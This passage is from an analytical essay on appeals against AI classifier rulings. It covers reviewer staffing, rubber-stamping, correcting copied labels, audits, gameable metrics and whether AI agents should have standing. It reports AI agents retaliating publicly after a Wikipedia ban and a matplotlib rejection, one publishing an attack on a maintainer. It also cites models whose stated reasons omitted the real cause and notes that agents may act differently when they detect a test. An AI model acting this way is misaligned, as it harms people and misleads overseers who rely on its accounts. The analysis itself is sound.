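Showing reviewers the evidence against a ruling has been tested less. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, Akhtar and Freeman (2026) propose a system in which AI agents argue for and against a classification and cite their sources. A person can accept, reject, change or add arguments, and the system recalculates the result and records each step. In the shop's case, one agent might cite the six-hour gap and another the late deliveries. Akhtar and Freeman illustrate the design with examples from heating and cooling equipment but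 have not tested whether it improves decisions. An obvious weakness of the existing software is that the agent that writes an argument also rates its strength.

Xu and colleagues took the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, and the smaller gain could be chance. Seeing an alternative mostly helped people agree with the model when it was right, but an appeal needs reviewers who can catch the model's mistakes.

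Operators can also plant cases with known errors among the real ones. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage, partly because people miss things they rarely encounter. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Planted cases let reviewers encounter errors more often and show whether reviewers are paying attention. This evidence comes from searching images, so the benefit for people reading case files is less certain.

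Reviewers should also know the classifier's true error rate. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), language models reviewed drafts, 30% of which contained a mistake. The models looked something up in all 40 reviews when told the true rate, but in only 11 of 40 when told it was 3%, and in that second group a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. People may react differently, but an association that advertises its classifier as 99% accurate should expect its own reviewers to believe that figure.

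A second reviewer catches some of what the first misses. If each of two reviewers independently misses 20% of wrongful rulings, both miss only 4%. In practice they often make the same mistakes, especially if both have read the classifier's reasons. In Xu and colleagues' data, the majority answer was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for individuals, a useful but much smaller gain. The second reviewer should not see the first's answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered accuracy whether people thought it came from an AI or from a human. Because a second review doubles the cost, it makes most sense for rulings that could close a business.

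Using another language model as the second reviewer is cheaper, but it may introduce new errors. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models made 4,551 judgments about whether work complied with given requirements. Detailed records of how the work was done led some of the models to confidently reject correct work, though the records did not make them miss more errors. A model like that would be a poor final judge of an appeal, but it could still point out issues for a person to check.

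### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a classifier handles 1,000,000 cases a day. It defers 2% of them (20,000) to human reviewers, and another 0.5% (5,000) lead to appeals, for a total of 25,000 reviews a day. At ten minutes each, they take about 4,170 hours, or a seven-hour day for roughly 600 reviewers. If the service runs every day and each reviewer works 220 days a year, the operator needs to employ nearly 1,000 reviewers.

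The table assumes that a reviewer costs €40 an hour. For comparison, it includes two figures from Worledge and colleagues' study. Trained annotators spent an average of 14.1 minutes checking each old court file, while the Los Angeles court's own attorneys have about four.

| Minutes per review | Basis | Hours a day | Reviewers on duty | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1 | Trained annotators of court files | 5,875 | 839 | €235,000 |
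| 10 | Assumption | 4,167 | 595 | €166,667 |
| 7.4 | Assumption, less 25.9% for AI assistance | 3,088 | 441 | €123,500 |
| 5 | Half the assumption | 2,083 | 298 | €83,333 |
| 4 | Los Angeles court attorneys | 1,667 | 238 | €66,667 |

Cutting each review from ten minutes to five saves €83,333 a day, or about €30 million a year. The effect on quality is less clear. If the reviewers' error rate rose from 6% to 8%, they would make 500 more wrong decisions a day, and the operator would save about €167 for each extra error. That saving would be worthwhile if the error blocked a command that the user could retry, but clearly not if it shut a shop out of its market.

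No experiment has measured how many more errors reviewers of rulings make under time pressure. In the tissue experiment, experts abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they were rushed. Worledge and colleagues' audit shows what can get through a hurried review. Of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount. Reviewers with more time might still have missed some of these mistakes, since even the trained annotators sometimes disagreed.

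Some reviews will also take far longer than the average. If one in a hundred is like the shop owner's and takes three and a half hours, those 250 cases add 833 hours a day, which requires another 119 reviewers. A manager who limits every review to ten minutes will save that money by giving too little time to the people with the most complicated disputes.

### Signs of rubber-stamping

A reviewer who almost always agrees with the classifier may be careless, or the classifier may be right. Comparing reviewers helps separate these explanations if the operator assigns cases at random. At ten minutes per case, a reviewer working seven hours a day handles 840 cases in 20 days. If colleagues change 10% of rulings, a reviewer with similar cases should change about 84. One who changes only five is almost certainly reviewing differently from them. If all the reviewers change very few, comparing them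 doesn't help, because they may all be equally careless.

Very short decision times are harder to justify. The Los Angeles files average about 55 pages, so a reviewer who takes four minutes has a little over four seconds a page to check the file against more than a dozen requirements. An experienced attorney can skip most of the pages but still has to open the delivery records to assess them. The operator should therefore record which documents a reviewer opened as well as how long the case was on the screen, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

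Planting cases with known errors gives the most direct evidence of whether a reviewer catches mistakes. If 2% of a reviewer's cases are planted, the reviewer will see about 17 of them in 20 working days. A careful reviewer who catches 80% will miss three or four on average, and has about a 1% chance of missing eight or more. A reviewer who confirms every decision will miss all 17. Planting 2% across the operation adds 500 reviews a day and requires 12 more reviewers. The planted cases have to be realistic, and the operator must keep them out of the public register.

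With 600 reviewers, though, a 1% chance means that six or seven careful people will miss eight or more planted errors each month. A bad month is therefore a reason to read more of a reviewer's decisions before drawing conclusions. If managers punish reviewers straight away, they may start changing correct rulings to be safe.

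## Correcting a ruling and checking the procedure

Suppose the reviewer reads the shop's delivery records, finds that the supplier had delivered late for months, and reverses the ruling. The association corrects its register the same day. But agents for 60 counterparties had already looked up the ruling and saved the label in their own lists of businesses to avoid. Those lists haven't changed, and some of the agents may have passed the label on to others that never use the register.

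Several older systems also have to correct labels that other people have copied. American credit agencies report on people's debts to lenders and employers, and anyone can dispute an entry under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, part of the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Companies called certificate authorities issue website certificates, small files that confirm an encryption key belongs to a particular site. If a thief steals the key, for example, the authority revokes the certificate within time limits set by the CA/Browser Forum (2026), in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules. Email blocklists name internet addresses that send spam, and mail servers use them to decide what to reject. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) sets out guidelines for running them.

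| | Credit report | Website certificate | Email blocklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act on a problem | 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more evidence | 24 hours for a stolen key, 5 days for inaccurate details | A reply within 2 days, or 7 at most |
| Time to publish the correction | "Promptly" | 24 hours | Equally prompt |
| How people with the old label find out | The agency tells past recipients whom the consumer names | The browser has to check | The mail server has to check |

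Revoking a website's certificate withdraws a favourable label, but the trader needs the association to withdraw an unfavourable one. An outdated copy of a ruling keeps an innocent trader out of the market. The harm from an outdated copy of a certificate falls on the site's visitors, who are exposed to a thief.

### Notice to everyone who relied on the ruling

When someone disputes an entry, the credit agency has five business days to pass the complaint and the evidence to whoever supplied the entry, usually a lender. The agency must investigate free of charge and delete or amend any entry that is wrong, incomplete or that it can't verify. It then has five business days to tell the consumer the result.

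The agency must notify people who have already read the report only if the consumer asks and names them. The duty covers only those who received the report in the past six months, or in the past two years if they wanted it for employment. The person harmed by the mistake therefore has to do much of the work of correcting it.

The retailers' association could do better, because its register can log every lookup. It could send the reversal to all 60 counterparties without waiting for a request, and require any that shared the label to share the correction too. The notice should identify the ruling by number, so that an insurer that raised the shop's premium because of the ruling can recalculate the premium.

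The notice should also state that the ruling was wrong from the start. Otherwise, someone reading the record could think the shop broke the rules for two months and then reformed. Similarly, if a certificate authority learns that a thief stole a key before the recorded revocation date, it should move that date back.

A mistake can also recur after it has been corrected. Under the credit reporting law, an agency may restore a deleted entry only if the lender certifies that it is complete and accurate, and the agency must then tell the consumer. In the shop's case, a rival could submit the official's message again, and the classifier might issue the same ruling because of the same six-hour gap. The association should attach the reversal to the message so that the reversal appears in any new case that relies on the message.

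### Checking before a refusal

Some notices will not arrive, so counterparties also need to check for themselves. The CA/Browser Forum advises browsers to check whether an authority has revoked a certificate but does not require it. As Mozilla's *CRLite* explains, a browser can either ask about each certificate as it encounters them or keep an up-to-date list of revocations. Asking typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds and revealed to the authority which site the user was visiting. Certificate authorities have been free to stop answering these queries since March 2024, according to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*.

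Desktop Firefox now updates a compact list of all known revocations every 12 hours. If a certificate authority takes the full 24 hours to revoke a certificate and another 24 to publish the change, Firefox may not receive the change for 60 hours. By Mozilla's count, Chrome's list contained only about 1% of the four million revocations.

The association faces the same choice. It can use its log of lookups to send individual notices, but it can also see from the log who is thinking of dealing with whom. If every agent downloaded the full list of current rulings each day, the association would learn much less and wouldn't need to know whom to notify.

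Counterparties have little reason to check a label, since each loses little by refusing one small shop. The association could forbid members to refuse a trader because of a label they have not checked in the past 24 hours. The shop's agent could then trigger a check by placing an order.

Some networks may not follow even a short time limit on saved copies. Tornevall, a small blocklist operator, rebuilds its list every hour and sets most entries to be stored for only five minutes, according to its *DNS Procedures for removals*. But it used to warn people that removal could take 24 to 48 hours, because other networks keep copies for different lengths of time.

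Certificate authorities sometimes miss deadlines for revoking certificates because revocation can take a working website offline. In one incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, a public issue tracker, the certificate authority DigiCert admitted that it would not revoke all of a faulty batch within five days. Another Bugzilla entry, *DigiCert*, records a delay in which several major customers had trouble replacing their certificates within 24 hours. The association would have less excuse for missing a deadline, because clearing a trader's name doesn't shut anyone else down.

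### Labels that expire

A label with an expiry date disappears even if every notice fails. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, now offers certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that revocation is unreliable, so a stolen key can remain dangerous until its certificate expires, which may take 90 days. The CA/Browser Forum cut the maximum life of all website certificates from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, and will cut it to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

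Entries on some blocklists expire even sooner. A SpamCop listing ends about 24 hours after the last spam report, and there is no form for requesting earlier removal, according to the email security company Palisade. Entries on one of Spamhaus's automatic lists expire after about three days, according to Palisade's *Email blocklist*, which gives no fixed time for entries that Spamhaus staff add by hand.

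Short listings work for spam because a spammer who carries on will soon be back on the list. For the same reason, Lewis and Sergeant favour removal on request, with "no questions asked", for lists that detect spam quickly. But an agent that gave in to an official may not get the chance to do so again for a year, so excluding it for one day would not deter anyone.

The association can avoid this problem by making saved copies of the label expire sooner than the exclusion. Suppose an exclusion lasts six months, but each copy expires after seven days unless the counterparty's agent fetches it again. If notices reach 54 of the 60 counterparties, the other six will stop refusing within a week. If those six saved their copies at evenly spread times, the average wait would be three and a half days.

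The association also has to decide what happens when the register is unavailable. Lewis and Sergeant describe blocklists that listed the entire internet when they closed down, to force mail servers to stop using them. Servers whose administrators hadn't noticed could then reject all their mail. A failed lookup should therefore count as no ruling, even though some guilty traders will be able to trade for a few days during an outage.

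### Repairing the loss

At the earlier rate of 50 a day, a 65-day appeal would have cost the trader 3,250. Correcting the label doesn't recover that money, and the older systems offer little compensation. A certificate authority may limit its liability even when it has broken the CA/Browser Forum's rules. Under American credit law, people can claim damages only from an agency that broke the law negligently or wilfully, so someone harmed by a careful agency's mistake gets only a corrected report.

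Lewis and Sergeant hold mail administrators responsible for what their servers block, because a blocklist has no effect unless someone uses it. They also note that a server can treat a listing as one factor among several. Counterparties could treat a ruling the same way, which would limit the damage from a wrongful ruling but make boycotts less predictable.

Because all members benefit from the shared rulings, they could also share the cost of mistakes. In the earlier example, the association issued 1,000 adverse rulings and reversed 80 of the 100 wrongful ones. Compensating each of those 80 traders with 3,250 would cost 260,000, or 26 for each of 10,000 members. Deciding appeals in ten days would reduce the total to 40,000, which would give the association a financial reason to decide them quickly.

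Lewis and Sergeant say that operators must never charge for removal from a blocklist, because this comes close to extortion. An appeal deposit that every successful appellant gets back is less objectionable, but the association shouldn't keep the deposits from unsuccessful appeals, because it would then profit from issuing more adverse rulings.

To protect the supplier's reputation, the public register should record only that the association has withdrawn its finding, without mentioning the late deliveries.

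### Finding other rulings with the same mistake

Suppose the reviewer also concludes that the classifier should never have treated a short gap as enough to prove motive. The delivery records concern only this shop, but that mistake may have affected thousands of agents.

The association can search its records for adverse rulings under the same version of rule 7 that cite only timing as evidence. Suppose it finds 1,200, of which 800 are wrongful. If wronged traders appealed at the same rate as people banned by Anthropic, about 3.5%, only 28 of the 800 would reach a reviewer. One reviewer spending ten minutes on each ruling would need 200 hours, or about 29 working days, to re-decide all 1,200. Many would take longer, because the reviewer would have to ask the traders for records.

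Suspending all 1,200 rulings during this work makes sense. At the earlier daily costs, leaving them in force would cost innocent traders 800 × 50 = 40,000 a day, while suspending them would let guilty traders do 400 × 20 = 8,000 of harm a day.

Blocklist operators already do something similar after a technical fault. Lewis and Sergeant report that many remove even slightly doubtful entries and disconnect the faulty component until they have checked it. One popular list deletes everything the component produced and publishes a short account of what went wrong. The association could do the same if it found that an order system's clock was wrong or that one informant had been altering messages.

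Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen without such a search. Blycha and colleagues cite it as a documented case of large-scale harm from automated decisions. The scheme estimated people's fortnightly earnings by averaging their annual income, then demanded repayment of welfare benefits. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal found in individual cases that averaging could not establish a debt. The government accepted those results without appealing, but it kept using averaging until late 2019 and continued to send demands to others with the same complaint.

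If a classifier has misread a rule in traders' favour, the association should normally apply the correct reading only to later conduct. Traders who relied on a published ruling that their conduct was permitted had no fair warning that it would be treated as a breach.

### Changing the rule, publishing the decision or retraining

Correcting past rulings doesn't stop the classifier from repeating the mistake. Abiri argues that remedies should fix rules as well as outcomes, and that operators should publish stable logs of their changes. The association could amend rule 7, publish the reviewer's decision as a precedent, or retrain the classifier.

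An amendment might say, "A cancellation soon after an official's message is not, by itself, proof of a breach." Everyone can read the amendment, and it comes from the people entitled to make the rules. But dishonest traders might look for ways around the new wording, and a rule that gains an exception after every appeal becomes hard to follow. Frequent amendments also weaken the stability that Hadfield and Weingast consider necessary for a boycott. Before adopting an amendment, the association can run the classifier on several hundred settled cases with both the old and new wording to see which labels change.

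A precedent shows how the rule applies to particular facts without changing the rule. The association can publish it quickly and give it to the classifier alongside rule 7, but the classifier may apply it to cases that are only superficially similar. One poorly reasoned decision can affect hundreds of rulings. Large traders could also influence how the rule develops by appealing their strongest cases and dropping those likely to set a precedent against them. The association should therefore let reviewers overrule a precedent openly, and record which later rulings relied on it.

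Retraining adjusts the classifier's internal parameters using decided cases. It may correct recurring errors that are hard to describe in a rule, but nobody can read the new parameters to see what the model learned. It can also change labels in unrelated cases, so the association has to test the retrained classifier as a new version.

Appealed cases make a poor training set because people choose whether to appeal. Suppose 100 of 1,000 adverse rulings are wrongful. All 100 wronged traders appeal, as do 25 of the 900 guilty ones, and reviewers decide every case correctly. The conduct was permitted in 80% of the appealed cases but in only 10% of all 1,000. A model trained on the appeals alone would overestimate the chance of innocence. The odds of innocence are 4 to 1 in the training set and 1 to 9 among all adverse rulings, so the model would overstate them by a factor of 36. If the appellants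 were otherwise typical of their groups, a perfectly trained model would estimate a 42% chance of innocence for a case where the true chance was 2%.

The association could correct this by giving each guilty appellant 36 times as much weight as each innocent one. That works only if it knows how often each group appeals, and weighting can't make up for traders who never appeal, perhaps because they can't read the notice. Traders' appeals also contain no missed violations, because nobody appeals against being cleared. A random sample of rulings that reviewers have decided afresh makes better training data, but the association must set some of those cases aside for testing.

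The best remedy depends on what went wrong. If rule 7 was unclear about timing, the rule-makers should amend it. If the rule was clear and the classifier misapplied it, adding a precedent is the quickest fix to try and the easiest to undo. Retraining is worth the extra risk when the same mistake persists despite clear instructions.

### Auditing rulings that nobody appealed

To learn how often the classifier is wrong, the association has to examine a random sample of rulings. Suppose reviewers re-decide 1,000 randomly chosen adverse rulings and find 80 wrongful, or 8%. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, the usual 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here, that is 8% ± 1.7 percentage points, or about 6.3% to 9.7%. If the classifier issued 200,000 adverse rulings that year, between about 12,600 and 19,400 were wrongful.

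The interval allows for luck in drawing the sample but not for auditors' mistakes, which can matter more. Suppose auditors err in 6% of cases, whether the original ruling was right or wrong. If only 23 of the 1,000 rulings were actually wrongful, the auditors would catch about 21 of them and wrongly mark about 59 sound ones as wrongful. That makes 80 in total, or 8%, when the true share is 2.3%. An audit therefore needs more safeguards than an ordinary review, such as two independent auditors and a third to settle disagreements. The auditors must also ask traders for missing evidence, since the file alone would not have cleared the shop.

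Disputes about motive may need a separate estimate of the error rate. If 50 of the 1,000 rulings concern motive and 20 of those are wrongful, the rate is 40%, with an interval of about 26% to 54%. The association can draw extra cases from small categories like this one and adjust for that when it calculates the overall rate.

The CA/Browser Forum requires certificate authorities to audit a random sample of at least 3% of their new certificates every quarter, and to have an independent audit with a public report at least once a year. The 3% figure would suit a classifier badly, because the precision of an audit depends mainly on the number of cases in the sample rather than their share of the total. An association with 400 rulings a quarter would examine 12, while the service with 1,000,000 cases a day would have to review 30,000 a day, more than all its deferred cases and appeals together.

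The association also has to sample permitted rulings to find missed violations, whose number is harder to estimate because they are rare. In the earlier example with 1,000,000 actions, the classifier labelled 980,600 as permitted, including 500 that were forbidden. A random sample of 1,000 permitted rulings would contain about 0.5 missed violations on average. Even if auditors found none, as many as 0.3% of permitted rulings, or about 2,900, could be wrong.

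Sampling more heavily where mistakes are likely works better. Suppose 400 of the 500 missed violations are among the 20,000 permitted rulings in which the classifier was least confident. A sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about 20 missed violations, enough to estimate the group's total at between roughly 230 and 570. The association still needs a sample from the other 960,600 permitted rulings, because they include violations that the classifier confidently permitted. Auditors should receive permitted and forbidden cases mixed together, with the original labels hidden.

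### Measures worth publishing

Publishing the results lets traders and counterparties judge how far to trust the rulings, but it also gives the association a reason to make its numbers look good.

| Measure | How an operator could improve the number without improving the system | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal rate on appeal | Reject more appeals, or withdraw weak rulings just before a decision | Count withdrawals as reversals, and have outsiders re-decide some rejected appeals |
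| Wrongful share of audited adverse rulings | Leave out difficult cases, or show auditors the original label | Let an outsider draw the sample |
| Missed violations among audited permitted rulings | Sample mostly routine actions | Report low-confidence rulings and complaints separately |
| Share of cases deferred to people | Defer many easy cases to appear cautious | Report how often reviewers independently reach the classifier's label |
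| Appeals per 1,000 adverse rulings | Make the appeal form hard to find | Ask a sample of excluded traders whether they knew they could appeal |
| Time to decide an appeal | Decide the easy cases first, or restart the clock whenever a document arrives | Report the slowest tenth and the age of undecided cases |
| Rulings corrected without an appeal | Correct many trivial errors and leave the serious ones | Report how many exclusions ended as a result |
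| Time until trade resumes | Stop the clock when the register changes | Measure when counterparties stop refusing orders |

A single figure for speed is especially easy to manipulate. If an office decides 60 appeals in two days each and 40 in a hundred days each, its median time is two days, although the average is about 41. The trader with a complicated case about motive is likely to be among the 40 who wait a hundred days.

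The association should also publish its failures. DigiCert had to explain its late revocations on a public tracker, where one commenter accused it of repeating "the same old list of reasons" that certificate authorities give for delay. The association could publish similar reports when it misses a deadline or finds a faulty batch of rulings.

It could also ask traders who have won appeals to place small test orders. If six of 60 counterparties still refuse them after the seven-day limit, their agents are using old copies of the ruling, even though the register is correct.

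## Whether an AI agent should be able to contest a ruling

So far only the trader has appealed. The agent cancelled the order and kept the logs, but it has had no part in the procedure except as the subject of the ruling. Standing is the entitlement to bring an appeal and be heard in it. The agent's role could range from nothing at all to standing in its own right:

- **No voice.** The appeals office disregards the agent's logs and anything it writes about the case.
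- **Evidence.** A reviewer may read the logs and question the agent, but only a person or company can appeal.
- **Filing for the principal.** The agent may draft, file and argue the trader's appeal, which the trader can withdraw at any time.
- **Filing in its own name, for accuracy.** The agent may appeal whether or not the trader does, because this corrects more mistakes. If it turns out not to, the association can end the arrangement.
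- **A right to be heard for its own sake.** The association owes the agent a hearing even if hearings never change a result.

Article 22 of the GDPR protects only living people, so it gives an agent no standing, but a private association can write its own rules.

### Four test cases

In the simplest case, the trader wants the ruling reversed and appeals. Suppose the delivery records are ambiguous, with four of twelve deliveries late, but the agent's log has an entry from 2 March, the day before the official's message, that ranks the supplier last and recommends replacing it. If the agent cannot take part in the appeal, the reviewer never sees this entry and may uphold a wrongful ruling. All the other positions let the reviewer read it.

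Three harder cases separate those positions:

- The trader is in hospital and misses the deadline.
- The trader wants the ruling to stand. The shop has a three-year contract with the company that supplies the agent, and the trader may leave early if the association rules against the agent. So the trader keeps quiet about the log.
- A thousand shops use copies of the agent. The classifier has issued the same ruling about each, and every copy files the same appeal.

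| | Trader appeals | Trader unreachable | Trader wants the ruling to stand | A thousand copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voice | Reviewer never sees the log | Ruling stands | Ruling stands | Traders appeal without the logs |
| Evidence | Log supports the trader | Ruling stands unless someone else can appeal | Ruling stands unless someone else can appeal | Traders appeal with the logs |
| Filing for the principal | Agent files and attaches the log | Agent files if the trader authorised it in advance | Agent may not file | 1,000 appeals within minutes, which the office can group |
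| Own name, for accuracy | A second appeal adds little | Agent files | Agent files against its principal's wishes | Office can decide one and apply the result to all |
| Own name, for its own sake | Agent gets a separate hearing | Agent files | Agent files against its principal's wishes | Each copy may be entitled to a hearing |

Appeals filed on the principal's behalf cover more cases than they seem to. The trader can authorise the agent in advance to appeal any adverse ruling, much as people grant a power of attorney before they fall ill. If the trader has not done so, the association can review the ruling automatically, as happens when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal. If the trader prefers a wrongful ruling, the association could let the company that supplies the agent appeal, since that company has money and a reputation at stake.

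The thousand copies are mainly a workload problem. At ten minutes each, their appeals would take 167 hours. If they all make the same point about timing, the office can decide one appeal and apply the result to the rest. That is harder to justify if each copy has a right to a hearing for its own sake, because 999 of them would not get one.

### What only the agent's records show

The argument that hearing agents would improve rulings has four premises:

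1. Some facts that bear on a ruling exist only in the agent's records.
2. An institution that classifies conduct has to be open to such facts.
3. The agent will present them accurately.
4. Nobody else can present them as well.

The claim about records is often true. A log may contain a price that another agent quoted, the text of a web page that has since changed, or the order in which the agent considered its options. But it may not contain the reason for the cancellation, because an agent doesn't necessarily record why it made a choice.

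Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011) gives theoretical support to the claim about openness. In its theory of classification institutions, buyers boycott only if the institution's labels are likely to match their own private judgments, so they need a way to bring their reasoning into its decisions.

Documents are not always enough without an explanation. Suppose the shop keeps so little stock that a delivery two days late leaves a shelf empty. A classifier that treats a two-day delay as trivial will find no business reason in the delivery records until someone explains how the shop works.

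The theory gives a stronger reason to hear the agents that must decide whether to join a boycott than to hear the accused agent they would shun. Hadfield and Weingast proved that a boycott can be stable if the institution has the right properties, but their prediction that it will hear the parties in an open process is a conjecture they draw from the model. The openness is meant to keep the buyers willing to boycott, and they extend it only in passing to the seller, who is in the position of the accused. The theory also calls for impersonal reasoning, so the log entry of 2 March should count for as much if the trader submits it as if anyone else does.

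The weakest premise in the case for letting an agent contest a ruling is that its account will be accurate. In the experiments on models' stated reasons, several models left out the detail that had changed their choice. Developers also train agents to help their principals, so an agent's account may favour the trader without any intent to deceive. A log entry made before the dispute is better evidence than an explanation written after it, though this may no longer hold if agents start writing their logs with future appeals in mind.

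The association can get better evidence about motive by rerunning the agent, which is impossible with a human witness. It would restore the agent's state from the morning of 3 March and run it 100 times with the official's message and 100 times without. Let *a* be the share of runs with the message in which the agent cancels the order, and *b* the share without it. If the message never makes a cancellation less likely, the chance that it caused a given cancellation is (*a* − *b*)/*a*.

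Suppose the agent cancels in 90 runs with the message and 81 without it. The chance that the message made the difference is then 9/90, or 10%, and the association should reverse the ruling. If the agent cancels in only 9 runs without the message, the chance is 90%. That is enough to uphold the ruling if a wrongful ruling does four times as much harm as a missed violation, because the threshold is then 80%. The test requires the same version of the model, with the same memory and tools. An agent that detects the test may behave differently. The agent doesn't need standing for the test to be run, but someone must have preserved it.

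The remaining claim, that nobody else can present the facts as well as the agent, holds mainly when the principal is missing or unwilling. Suppose this is true of 50 out of 1,000 adverse rulings, and 5 of the 50 are wrongful. With the success rates used earlier, appeals would reverse 4 of those 5 and wrongly clear 4.5 of the 45 guilty agents on average. If a wrongful ruling counts as a loss of 100, a missed violation as 25 and a review as 4, the net gain is 400 − 112.5 − 200 = 87.5. This gain is small, and the association would get the same gain by automatically having a person review those 50 rulings. Letting the agent file in its own name is better only if the agent adds something that a reviewer with full access to its logs would miss.

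### Fuller on taking part in a decision

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Fuller (1978) gives a reason for hearing people that doesn't depend on what they know. In Fuller's account, a process is adjudication if an institution guarantees the affected party a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. Judging at a livestock fair isn't adjudication, even if the judge is impartial, because nothing obliges the judge to listen to the farmers. Since argument is the party's only means of influence, the hearing would be a farce if the decision weren't even meant to be rational.

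This argument applies to the agent only if the association's appeals are adjudication, the ruling affects the agent, and hearing the trader instead is not enough.

An association could reply that its classifier is more like the livestock judge. The comparison is fair for software that blocks a single command, and few people would want a hearing about a blocked command. It is less convincing when a ruling shuts a shop out of its market and the association promises to consider arguments on appeal.

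It is harder to say whether the ruling affects the agent in the relevant sense. The agent can no longer place orders, but the trader bears the loss. Fuller observes that anyone who claims something as a right, rather than just asking for it, must be relying on some principle against which the claim can be tested. A language model can easily produce such a claim and cite a principle for it, which shows that it can take part in an argument but not that it has interests the ruling could harm.

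If only the trader has something to lose, hearing the trader satisfies Fuller's requirement, and the agent can speak for the trader as a lawyer would. The participation argument therefore supports letting an agent file for its principal. It supports a hearing for the agent itself only if the agent can also be shown to have interests of its own.

Fuller's article also contains a warning that applies to the thousand copies. Fuller calls a problem "polycentric" when a decision on one point changes what is right at many others, as pulling one strand of a spider's web changes the tension in all of them. In one example, a court finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at a crossing that is just like every other crossing on the line. Building underpasses everywhere might kill more people, through blasting accidents for instance, than it saved, but a suit by one injured person can't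 bring all of that before the court.

A finding that one copy's method of scoring suppliers was a cover for political pressure would similarly apply to all 1,000 shops and to every supplier they had dropped. Hearing that copy would give the others no real chance to argue. Fuller thought managers or agreements between the parties should settle strongly polycentric problems. For the copies, that could mean that the rule-makers decide the matter or the developer changes the agent. But Fuller also recognised that nearly every case has some polycentric element, and that courts can handle it if they are willing to revise precedents as new problems appear.

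### Two agents that protested in public

Another argument for an appeals channel is that an agent with no formal way to object may object in worse ways. Two protests by agents are well documented, one about a ban and one about a rejection.

In March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers identified an account called TomWikiAssist as an AI agent that had been writing articles. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the agent admitted it was an AI, and an editor blocked it. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk page, and the agent used its page to post a complaint about one editor's conduct, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks. It noted that the block kept it from filing a formal complaint and asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one.

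The agent then lost access to the talk page too, and it took the dispute to a blog and a social network for AI agents. "The talk page is silent now. I can't reply," it wrote on the blog, as quoted in 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. The agent acknowledged that the ban was in line with Wikipedia's policies, according to Gizmodo. It objected to how editors had treated it, so an appeal limited to whether the ruling was correct would not have covered its objection. The blog left out the conduct complaint, so there is reason to check an agent's account of a dispute against the record.

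The other agent, MJ Rathbun, submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the code because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then published a post attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments about the dispute sided with the agent, mostly where people had a direct link to the agent's blog.

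Neither case clearly shows that an agent decided on its own to resist. Tom's Guide's *'I'm being censored'* reports that a human operator directed the Wikipedia agent's protests. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* gives a milder account, in which the operator said he might have suggested writing about the episode. MJ Rathbun's operator later came forward anonymously and described very light supervision, according to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Giving the agent a complaints form will not satisfy an operator who wants a public fight.

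The safety argument also assumes that an agent would use a formal channel instead of protesting publicly. The Wikipedia case gives this some support, because the agent used the talk page while it could and went elsewhere afterwards. In the matplotlib case, however, the agent published its attack even though GitHub, where it had submitted its code, gives every such submission a public discussion thread. Most appeals also fail, so a channel prevents protests only if agents don't protest after they lose.

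An appeal channel must also prevent more harm than the burden it creates. Suppose that without one, 20 of every 1,000 excluded agents protest and each causes 1,000 units of harm, for a total of 20,000. If all 1,000 agents appeal and each review imposes a burden equal to 4 units of harm, the total burden is 4,000 units, so the channel is worthwhile only if it prevents more than a fifth of the protests. Nobody has measured what share it would prevent.

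Developers can also reduce resistance directly, by training agents to accept rulings or requiring permission before they publish. Those measures would have helped in both cases, and they don't depend on an agent being satisfied with a procedure. But they could fail, and an appeal channel that takes little effort to run would then warn people early that an agent objects.

### How an AI company lets its model disagree

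Anthropic has given the most detailed account of how its model, Claude, may disagree. Its constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, lets Claude decline all or part of a task. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Claude should do so as a "transparent conscientious objector within the conversation". It doesn't have to give its reasons, but it should make clear that it is not helping, and it should not deliberately do worse work while implying that it is doing its best.

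This channel lets Claude refuse but not appeal, because its objection doesn't oblige anyone to decide the matter again. The constitution says that Anthropic will weigh Claude's objections against other considerations, including commercial strategy, but does not commit it to honouring them. It also makes safety Claude's first priority, and safety includes not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. Claude may therefore disagree as long as it leaves the decision with people. An association could apply the same condition to an agent that thinks a ruling is wrong.

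Anthropic also has an internal team that examines whether advanced AI systems could be conscious. Fortune (2026) reports that other labs do not. Eleos AI Research, a non-profit, works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences and well-being. Eleos's director, Robert Long, thinks such self-reports deserve scepticism but are still worth collecting, partly because they could become more meaningful as models improve. These interviews are a form of consultation and give Claude no power to reopen a decision.

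### The argument from moral status

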